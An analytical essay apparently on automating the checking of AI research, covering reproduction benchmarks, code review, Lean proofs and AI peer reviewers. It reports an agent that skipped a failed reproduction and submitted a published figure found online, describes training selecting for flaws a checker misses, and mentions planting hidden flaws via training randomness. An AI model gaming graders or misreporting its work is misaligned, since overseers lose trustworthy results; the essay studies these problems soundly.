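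His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But verifying that a program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Leike's everyday examples may have the same selection problem. Reviewing a paper takes 12 hours partly because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake.

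One reason is that a checker does not have to handle arbitrary programs, because it can send back anything it cannot follow and ask for something simpler. A laboratory could require every agent to supply seeds, full logs and a plan written before the experiment, and throw out any result without them. It would lose a few good results, but that seems worth it. Confirming an error is also usually much easier than confirming that there are none, so a person can use an AI critic that points to specific errors even without fully trusting it.

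This answer fails when a flawed result looks clean, as Leike conceded. He pointed out that someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and that an evaluator who does not know the trick will see nothing wrong in the training code. He also thought that evaluation might lose its advantage when the evaluator cannot safely run the code, since rewriting a program from scratch could then be easier than finding what somebody had hidden in it.

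For ordinary experiments, where agents make mistakes but do not hide them, I think Wentworth's objection mostly limits how far the principle extends.

### Results that fool the checker

Agents can produce misleading results without intending to deceive, because training favors whatever passes the checker. Suppose a checker catches every fault except tuning the new recipe while leaving the old one on its default settings. At first, the agent tunes both recipes 30 times as often as it tunes only the new one. Few changes help, so a fair comparison shows a gain and passes one time in ten. An unfair comparison makes almost any change look good, so it passes nine times in ten.

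If each round of training makes a behavior more or less common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of fair to unfair comparisons falls from 30:1 to 10:3 after one round and 10:27 after two. By then, 73% of the agent's attempts contain the flaw that the checker cannot detect, and the share of attempts that pass has risen from 13% to 68%. Judged by its pass rate, the agent seems to have become a much better researcher.

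Real training is messier than this, but it has an effect in the same direction. Even without training, a researcher who reruns an agent until the checker approves is also selecting for errors the checker misses.

Developers can respond by keeping one checker out of the agent's training and using it only for audits, or by retraining the checker on faults that deeper audits find. Leike's own reply was that people can over-optimize any proxy for good research, but that a proxy may be useful for a while before they need a better one. Human reviewers have blind spots too, and agents trained on human approval will find them. So the objection gives little reason to expect that people will keep checking experiments themselves, and more reason to expect that a laboratory which automates checking early will do it badly unless it keeps paying for new ground truth.

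### Expensive answers and missing answers

Tasks can be hard to verify for several different reasons. Some are hard only because checking is expensive. For example, a laboratory can find out whether a change that helps a small model also helps a large one, but it has to train the large model. This check meets Wei's condition of objective truth but not those of speed and scale. Cheaper computing lowers the cost, as does a medium-sized test that predicts the large run well.

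Spending more money helps less with the other problems. Experts may disagree about what a good answer would be, as they do about whether a finding is interesting. An outcome may depend on so many other things that a single case teaches almost nothing, so the low-noise condition isn't met. The work may also come from a system that is hiding its faults, so even an expensive inspection can miss them.

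Deciding what a result is worth combines these problems. Predictions about whether the 1.2-point gain will carry over to a bigger model are expensive to score, but I expect machines to learn to make them long before they learn the rest. Whether a laboratory should prefer better reasoning to lower running costs depends on what the laboratory wants, which no experiment can settle.

Checking might be automated sooner if a checker trained on thousands of cheap cases also judged expensive ones well. Karpathy says one can only hope for this kind of generalization. Much of the disagreement about when machines will acquire judgment is about how far such generalization extends.

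Briggs makes a similar distinction for the social sciences. He thinks that how far to believe a claim depends on whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly and interpreted the tests correctly, and whether new data would give a similar result. Checking the first two mostly involves working with existing information, and he expects most of that work to be automatable soon. He finds judgments about measurement and interpretation harder to automate at present, though he says this could change.

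Replication on new data has to wait for the data to be collected, whether people or AI do the checking, so the delay gives people no advantage. Claims that rest on regular surveys could be retested cheaply with each new wave, but other claims need new and costly fieldwork. Briggs expects AI to make things worse at first, because the number of plausible papers will grow with AI capability while replications will grow only as fast as data collection. He also notes that when a study took months, its existence showed that the author thought the question worth checking, while a study that takes little effort is much weaker evidence of that.

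### What faster checking is worth

Laboratories have a growing financial reason to try to automate checking. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole process can speed up.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on execution and 10 on checking. The table shows how long the same work takes as each part gets faster.

| Execution (hours) | Checking (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
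|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If a researcher spends 30 hours on execution and 10 on checking, agents that cut execution time to zero would make the work at most 4 times as fast. Cutting checking to 2 hours as well would make it 20 times as fast. Faster checking therefore helps more as execution time falls. Halving the checking time at the start would save only 5 of the 40 hours, a speedup of 1.14, but once execution takes no time, it would double the researcher's output.

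The example leaves out time spent waiting for computers, which agents cannot remove. If that takes 4 of the 30 execution hours and agents reduce the rest to zero, the speedup is 2.9. Also cutting checking to 2 hours raises it to 6.7. The example also assumes that the researcher checks everything as before. Researchers with cheap agents may run far more experiments for each one they use, which adds checking, or they may skim most results and look closely at only a few.

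Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If they read at the same pace as before, an hour of daily review would become eight hours. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

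In this case, machine checking did follow soon after machine execution. Human review is still a bottleneck, though, so people evidently still do much of the checking. Code is also a favorable case because it comes with test suites and a record of past incidents. Many research results lack these aids, yet the financial pressure to automate checking them is just as strong. A laboratory saves as many hours with a poor checker as with a good one, at least until it has to deal with the missed mistakes, so this pressure is weak evidence that automated checks will be good.

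### When do forecasters expect machines to judge?

Few forecasters predict when checking itself will be automated. Most predict when coding or research as a whole will be, so readers have to infer how they treat judgment from how they define those milestones.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after it announced its research intern. The intern carries out tasks that people define, while the researcher is meant to make further progress on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI plans to automate execution first and gives no date for letting machines decide which results to pursue. A supervised system could meet the target while people still make that decision. The date is also a company's goal for its own product, not a neutral forecast.

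The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, treats coding and research judgment as separate skills and simulates progress in stages. In the first stage, AI systems take over all of a leading company's coding. In the second, they acquire "research taste", which the group defines as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers obsolete. Full automation of judgment therefore comes after full automation of coding, but the forecasters assume this order and the simulations do not test it. Taste can already improve during the coding stage, though, and the better it is when that stage ends, the shorter the next one is.

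The forecasters expect a fairly short gap. Eli Lifland put the chance of reaching superintelligence at 30% within one year of full coding automation and 60% within three. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a later milestone than the superhuman researcher. His figures therefore imply at least a 60% chance that AI judgment matches the best human judgment within three years of full coding automation. The model's own three-year estimate was 43%, which Lifland raised to account for factors it omits, such as AI speeding up hardware production.

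Daniel Kokotajlo has since moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland has moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. The group now defines the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's odds are both right, machine judgment would more likely than not match the best researchers' by mid-2031, though neither of them has made this combined forecast.

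In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI systems that speed up AI research can keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. They give no date for when judgment will be automated, but write that a shortage of human labor could hold progress back if agents can do only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste.

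They also expect AI to help more where verification takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, than where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. Progress can therefore speed up at first and then slow. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI improves only the step that is easy to verify. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and removing it cuts the total only to 50. By Amdahl's law, applied here to algorithms instead of working hours, overall efficiency can at most double until AI also improves the other step.

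Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain per point at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they see evidence that it has been rising. The estimate rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to overstate it. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. That speedup depends partly on whether the model can tell which of its own results are worth keeping.

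## Which checks do machines already perform?

Machines already do much of the work of reproducing published results, reviewing code and verifying mathematical proofs. AI systems also do a large part of the underlying work in these areas, so if automated checking soon follows automated execution, that pattern should be visible there. The order has differed between areas. Programs could check proofs long before AI systems could find new ones, whereas agents were writing a lot of code before AI systems reviewed much of it.

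### Reproducing published results

Reproducing a result means running the code again, so at this level running an experiment and checking it take nearly the same skill. The main test of that skill is *CORE-Bench* (September 2024), a benchmark of 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, an agent receives a paper's code, its data and a short file of notes. It has to install whatever the code needs, run it and answer questions about the output, such as which study group had the highest median on a heart measurement. The correct answers are known in advance, so a program can grade the agent's answers.

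Agents succeeded on about 20% of the benchmark's hardest tasks in 2024. Fifteen months later, the top agents scored so close to full marks that the benchmark could no longer rank them.

Some of that progress came from better scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of what it has done. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a score of 26.7% for GPT-5 with the scaffold that the benchmark's makers had written. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported 84.6% for the same model with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though on a corrected set of tasks. In the same paper, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the older scaffold and 94.9% with Codex on identical tasks. So a machine checker's low score may partly reflect its scaffold.

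High scores also exposed faults in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors among its 45 hardest tasks, including wrong answers in the key, badly worded questions and tasks that no one could solve. Another 20 tasks let an agent read the answer from a file that the original researchers had left behind, without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. The team found them by having GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then reading the flagged tasks and all the failed ones by hand. After the repairs, the best agent still scored 100% on 39 tasks, and the top scores were about as high on 19 further tasks drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

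In one of the remaining failures, an agent found its data folder empty because the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one from the wrong experimental condition. If it had submitted the right one, a grader using only an answer key would have counted the run as a successful reproduction, even though the agent had reproduced nothing.

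The agents also couldn't tell which of their runs had worked. In repeated trials, five OpenAI models passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. A laboratory therefore can't use an agent's confidence to choose which reproductions a person should check.

CORE-Bench has a more basic limitation, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. It includes only papers whose results could be reproduced, all of them from Code Ocean, a site that hosts ready-to-run code. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. An agent taking this test never has to conclude that a paper is wrong, so it never has to work out whether a mismatch comes from the paper or from its own mistake. A newer benchmark, REPRO-Bench,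 includes weak papers and asks agents to grade each one's reproducibility from 1 to 4, but agents still do poorly on it.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested how much an agent helps a person. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions of up to three hours. They used a GPT-5.4 agent in half of the sessions and no AI in the other half. Working alone took 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions ran out of time. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

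This is strong evidence that agents save time but weaker evidence that they check well, because nobody had independently established whether each result should reproduce. People stepped in during the other six sessions, mostly to help with setup, running code, comparing results and investigating discrepancies.

### Replicating papers with an agent's help

Researchers outside AI laboratories have begun to use agents this way on published work. In 2026 Roger Pielke, who writes about climate and science policy, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat the analysis in a paper he and Chris Landsea published in 1999. The paper found that hurricanes did much more damage in the United States in years of La Niña than in years of El Niño, the two phases of a Pacific climate cycle. The new analysis confirmed this for 1925 to 1997 and found the same pattern in the 28 seasons since.

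When Pielke switched to current temperature records, thresholds and damage estimates, a few borderline years changed category. For example, the count of El Niño years before 1998 fell from 22 to 20. He could tell that these were harmless changes in the data because he knew how he had made the original choices. Someone replicating a stranger's paper would have to decide whether the two missing years were an error.

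A much larger audit, of work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, shows how far people can disagree about such decisions. Their estimates of the income and wealth of the richest American households have supported arguments for a wealth tax. In the autumn of 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen shared the audit, in which one or more anonymous people had used AI tools to check 138 of their papers. According to Pielke, it listed 147 serious problems, of which 53 were major defects and 94 were major contested choices. The auditors concluded that no problem overturned a core result, and that the main results generally kept their direction but often not their headline magnitudes. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before California voted on a billionaire tax.

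Almost two-thirds of the listed problems are contested choices, which no rerun can settle. For instance, how to assign untaxed income to households depends on what the number should measure. The 53 alleged defects should be easier to settle, but the auditors published neither their code nor their data, so outsiders could not rerun the audit. Pielke argues that replications must be open to replication, and he expects AI tools to turn up both real errors and false claims of error.

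In this kind of work, machines took over checking at about the same time as execution, as one would expect when the two are nearly the same task. People still have to decide what a mismatch means. They may have more of this work than before, because an agent can list 147 alleged problems much faster than economists can go through them.

### Reviewing code

Software was checked automatically long before AI began writing it. Engineers write tests, small programs that run code and compare its output with the expected answer, and a colleague usually reads the change too. At Anthropic, the amount of code has grown faster than people can read it since 2024, and by June 2026 an automated Claude reviewer was also reading changes. AI therefore began reviewing code within about two years of starting to write it.

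This AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents. Those bugs had all got past the checks the company had at the time, so the figure measures what the reviewer adds to those checks, and it is fairly impressive.

The figure is much weaker evidence about whether the AI reviewer could replace people. Suppose human reviewers stop 90 of every 100 bugs, and the other ten cause incidents. Adding an AI reviewer that catches a third of those ten leaves about seven. If the company then drops human review, the result depends on how many of the other 90 the AI reviewer would catch. Anthropic's test didn't measure this, because those bugs never caused an incident. If the AI reviewer caught only a third of them too, about 67 of the 100 bugs would get through. To match the human reviewers, it would have to catch about 96% of the bugs they now stop.

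Tests need checking too. SWE-bench Pro is a programming benchmark that gives an agent a real software project and a description of what to change, then grades its work with a set of tests. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge, but Nadgir and colleagues found a similar rate, with 15 errors among 45 CORE-Bench tasks.

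A test can fail by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. It might require a function name that isn't in the task description, or it might skip the one case in which the agent's code crashes. If 30% of tasks were broken and all of them rejected good work, a perfect agent would score only 70%, and an agent that scored 65% would have solved 93% of the sound tasks. If the broken tasks instead accepted anything, an agent that couldn't solve a single sound task would still score 30%. Without an audit, nobody could tell from the score which kind of failure had occurred.

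Faulty tests do more damage when a laboratory uses them to train an agent. Wei's verifier's law applies equally when a program scores answers wrongly, so the agent learns to exploit the program's errors.

Replacing an old benchmark doesn't remove the problem. Nadgir and colleagues describe a habit of retiring a benchmark once the top scores bunch together and moving to a harder one, as in the move from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro. A benchmark's faults become visible only when agents are good enough for their failures to look suspicious, which is about when developers are ready to move on. People still have to notice that a grader is wrong, although they can have a model search the logs first, as with CORE-Bench.

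### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. A mathematician writes each definition and proof step as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) explains that if Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the assumptions are reasonable and that the conclusion matches the original question.

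noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, lists three things that the kernel's approval does not cover: extra axioms that the author has added, shortcuts around the kernel, and whether the formal statement is faithful to the informal one. Lean can print the axioms that a proof relies on, so a reader can spot extra assumptions quickly. But no command will report whether the statement means what its author claims.

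Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem someone meant to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean and forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof of that statement, but it would have nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. Any mathematician would notice this mistake, but the same kind of mistake could be very hard to see in a statement that depends on twenty specialized definitions.

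In mathematics, machines could check proofs before they could write them. Proof assistants are decades old, but mathematicians did not use them routinely because translating a proof into code took too much labor. AI systems now do much of that translation. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a system called LeanMarathon that formalized seven theorems from two papers, with no gaps in the code, in runs its makers call autonomous.

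OpenAI has used one model both to find proofs and to formalize them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, reports results on ten open problems. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people and the model together turned them into manuscripts, and then the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. A month later OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

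Medvedev and colleagues tried to apply the method to empirical science. In their system, an AI agent proposes assumptions and a conclusion, a scientist approves or rejects them, and Lean checks the reasoning in between. They gave two agents four small problems each, such as estimating the number of fish in a lake or predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools, and all eight runs ended with a correct answer and an accepted proof. The human reviewer read between 16 and 97 lines per run, about an eighth of the total, over one to six rounds of review. Nobody knows how well this would work on a problem without a textbook answer.

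Formal proof also has a limit that better agents won't remove. No number of observations logically implies a theory, so a scientist can prove an empirical claim only after assuming something like a probability model. For the agent that reported a 1.2-point gain from a new training recipe, a Lean proof could certify the calculation that luck with the questions would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time. It could not settle the doubts that matter for most AI experiments, such as whether the questions measure reasoning or whether the scoring script read the answers correctly.

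### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest trial of machine-checked mathematics so far began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

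OpenAI released roughly half of its collection of AI-written mathematics before a proof checker had accepted the arguments, though published figures differ. Its repository gives Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results came out without full verification. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs.

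OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating hypotheses more clearly. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so presumably none of the three had a complete formal proof.

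The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The error rate is at least that high, because the count includes only manuscripts in which someone had found faults by the next day. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the faults, while Scientific American, as Infobae reports, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that lack a Lean version.

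Checking that a proof is correct does not settle how valuable the result is. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a formal proof. If that sample is typical, the share of number theory manuscripts with formal proofs is far below the average for the release, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to how thoroughly machines have checked any one field.

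Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Readers need to know about the failures to judge the successes, as an earlier Google DeepMind project shows.

### Why most of what passes can be wrong

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, then checks and revises them, without using Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). An AI verifier screened the answers, and human experts then graded those that passed.

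| Stage | Number | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 | |
| Answers that experts graded | 200 | 137 had a serious flaw |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 50 did not answer the intended problem |
| Answers to the intended problem | 13 | 8 solutions were already in the literature |
| Seemingly new solutions | 5 | |

The verifier cut the experts' reading from 700 answers to about 200. But the experts rejected as flawed more than two-thirds of the answers it passed, and they had to read about 15 answers for each one that solved the intended problem. The count of new solutions has also shrunk. Feng and colleagues stopped counting one problem as newly solved after finding that the model had rediscovered an existing solution, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) puts the number at four.

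A verifier does not have to be very bad to produce such a record. Suppose a system answers 1,000 hard problems and gets 100 right, and a verifier passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of what it passes is wrong. That fraction depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that were right before checking.

| Right answers among 1,000 | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
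|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The checker is equally good in every row, and only the difficulty of the problems changes. So a checker that does well on benchmark problems, where many answers are right, can disappoint on open problems, where few answers are right.

Aletheia's verifier passed at least 23% of the flawed answers, assuming that the 200 graded answers were typical and that there was one answer per problem. On those assumptions, about 67 of the 212 answers it passed were technically correct and 145 were flawed. At most 633 of the 700 answers were flawed, and 145 is 23% of 633. If an answer to the wrong problem also counts as a mistake, the figure is at least 29%.

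The same arithmetic applies when a checker searches mostly sound work for errors, as in the audit of Saez and Zucman. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims contain a mistake, and an AI auditor flags 90% of the mistaken claims and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 mistaken claims and 49 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for that audit. Without them, the 53 major defects it listed are best treated as possible errors that still need checking.

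A second checker helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first example, 90 right and 90 wrong answers passed. A second checker with the same error rates, but independent errors, would pass 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so 90% of the answers that passed both checks would be right. If it made some of the same mistakes as the first checker and passed half of the wrong answers, only 64% would be right. A copy of the first checker that repeated all its verdicts would leave the share at 50%, however many times a laboratory ran it.

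The formal proof checker Lean accepts essentially no invalid proofs, so a proof it accepts is valid even if the system that wrote it fails 99% of the time. If Aletheia had been able to write all its answers in Lean, the experts could have skipped the 137 flawed ones, but they would still have had to find the 50 that correctly proved the wrong statement.

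## Can AI reviewers judge research papers as well as experts?

Lean cannot certify most experimental results, so scientists rely on peer review. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, a few researchers in the same field read it, list its weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Their reviews mix the upper three levels of checking. A reviewer might report a mistake in a table, argue that the data do not support the conclusion, and say that the question wasn't worth asking. Researchers test AI reviewers mainly by asking experts which of two reviews they prefer, or by counting how many known errors a reviewer finds. AI reviewers do very well in the preference tests, but their results on finding errors are uneven.

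### Reviews that editors prefer

The most favorable result for AI reviewers comes from Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University. Harvard's rapidPeer service pays academics to review drafts before the authors submit them to journals. King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in each pair, using rapidPeer's own criteria. According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 picked the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals compared 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgments. King said the two had expected to find a justification for human reviewing. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

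If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 judgments out of 30. Those judgments cover only ten papers, so luck could have affected the result a lot. If Claude's review were better for three papers in four, it would still win all ten pairs about 6% of the time, so even winning all ten would be weak evidence that Claude's review nearly always wins.

GPT-5.5 judged many more pairs, but it is less independent. It may favor the orderly prose that language models write, even when the model is from another company. The political scientist Musgrave criticizes King and Worthington for not testing this. They could, for example, have had a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the points, and checked whether GPT-5.5 still preferred Claude's reviews.

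Musgrave, who worked partly from a critique he had Claude write, also objects that the judges did not have the papers to refer to. If so, a review that invented a flaw in a paper's statistics could look as good as one that found a real flaw. The editors rated the quality of the reviews, but nobody measured whether the criticisms were correct.

The AI conference AAAI-26 gave nearly 23,000 submissions a clearly labeled AI review alongside the human ones. According to the newsletter Scalene, participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. Authors were judging reviews of their own work, so they knew the papers but were hardly neutral.

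A team at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to measuring correctness by having expert scientists judge each comment in a review separately. On the website for its own tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, the team reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat the top reviewer on just under a third of papers. All three models are now outdated. Matching the best of several reviewers is hard, so GPT-5.2's result suggests that a good AI reviewer was already at least as useful as a typical human one.

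### How reliable are human reviewers?

Human reviewers miss most errors. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 reviewers found, on average, 2.6 of nine major errors (29%). Short training courses helped only slightly.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) analyzes the scores that reviewers gave to 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reliability of one reviewer's score was 0.327. In other words, only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers, while the rest depended on who happened to review them. Averaging several reviewers helps, according to a standard formula:

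*reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the reliability of one. ICLR averages about four reviewers per paper, which gives a reliability of 0.66. Reaching 0.9 would take 19 reviewers per paper, far more than any conference can recruit.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found similar disagreement among the reviewers of 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship.

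AI reviewers compare well with human reviewers. Guo had models rank papers that were still under review. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human's reached 0.23. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.32 on 119 papers, against 0.14 for the third human. The samples are small enough that the true advantage could be zero, but these models are unlikely to agree with reviewers much less than another reviewer does.

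However, a reviewer can agree with the others and still be wrong. If polished writing impresses everyone, a reviewer that rewards polish will make the same mistakes as the others.

### The same paper with a different score

AI reviewers don't always give the same paper the same score. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland generated nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten reviews of each paper under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Scores stayed within one point across the ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers.

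This failure seems less serious than Voss suggests, because ten identical scores in a row is a strict test. If GPT-6 Sol were equally consistent on every paper, giving its usual score about 94% of the time would produce the 56.5% figure. Human reviewers vary much more. The remaining variation in its scores matters mostly for papers near the acceptance threshold.

A reviewer can also be consistent but useless, as it would be if it scored every paper 6. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI judges on agents' attempts at open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra's later decisions agreed perfectly across runs partly because it never let a submission through the earlier ones.

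AI reviewers' scores vary far more between models than between runs of one model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three of six AI reviewers rated at least 96% of the same 150 papers a weak accept or better, while the other three were stricter.

A new version of the same model can change the verdicts. Guo gave an older and a newer Claude model the same 183 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions, with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% good enough to accept. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10%. Between two Gemini models, the share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. In other samples from the same conference, about 30% of human reviews favored acceptance, so the older models accepted too many papers and the newer ones too few. Telling the Claude models that about 30% of submissions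 are accepted did not close the gap.

The newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, also wrote different criticisms from Opus 4.6. Guo removed the scores from both models' reviews and had the models rate the criticisms alone. On 79 papers, Opus 5.5's criticisms accounted for about 35 percentage points of a 51-point drop in the share accepted. After Guo had the criticisms rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. A third model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find more than twice as many real faults, but its verdicts match human reviewers' standards no better. Guo concludes that AI reviewers should find possible problems and rank papers, while people decide how much each problem matters.

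The rankings change much less than the scores when the model changes. On 57 papers, the two Claude models' rankings correlated at 0.73. When each model accepted its own top 30%, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. A laboratory that filters experiments with an AI reviewer can therefore keep the ranking, but it needs people to reset the pass mark whenever it changes models.

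### How many planted errors do AI reviewers find?

AI reviewers did poorly in early tests with planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on an older set of 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, but it ran on a small model that anyone can download.

The leading companies' models do much better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak notes that the best setup in another benchmark, which covered eight subject areas, reached a similar 71.6%.

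Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The researchers also gave the twelve systems unaltered copies and counted the alarms that were clearly false. One of the systems, Skepthical, is their own. It checks equations with algebra software, runs code to check numbers and reads the cited papers.

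| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Clearly false alarms, astrophysics | Clearly false alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |

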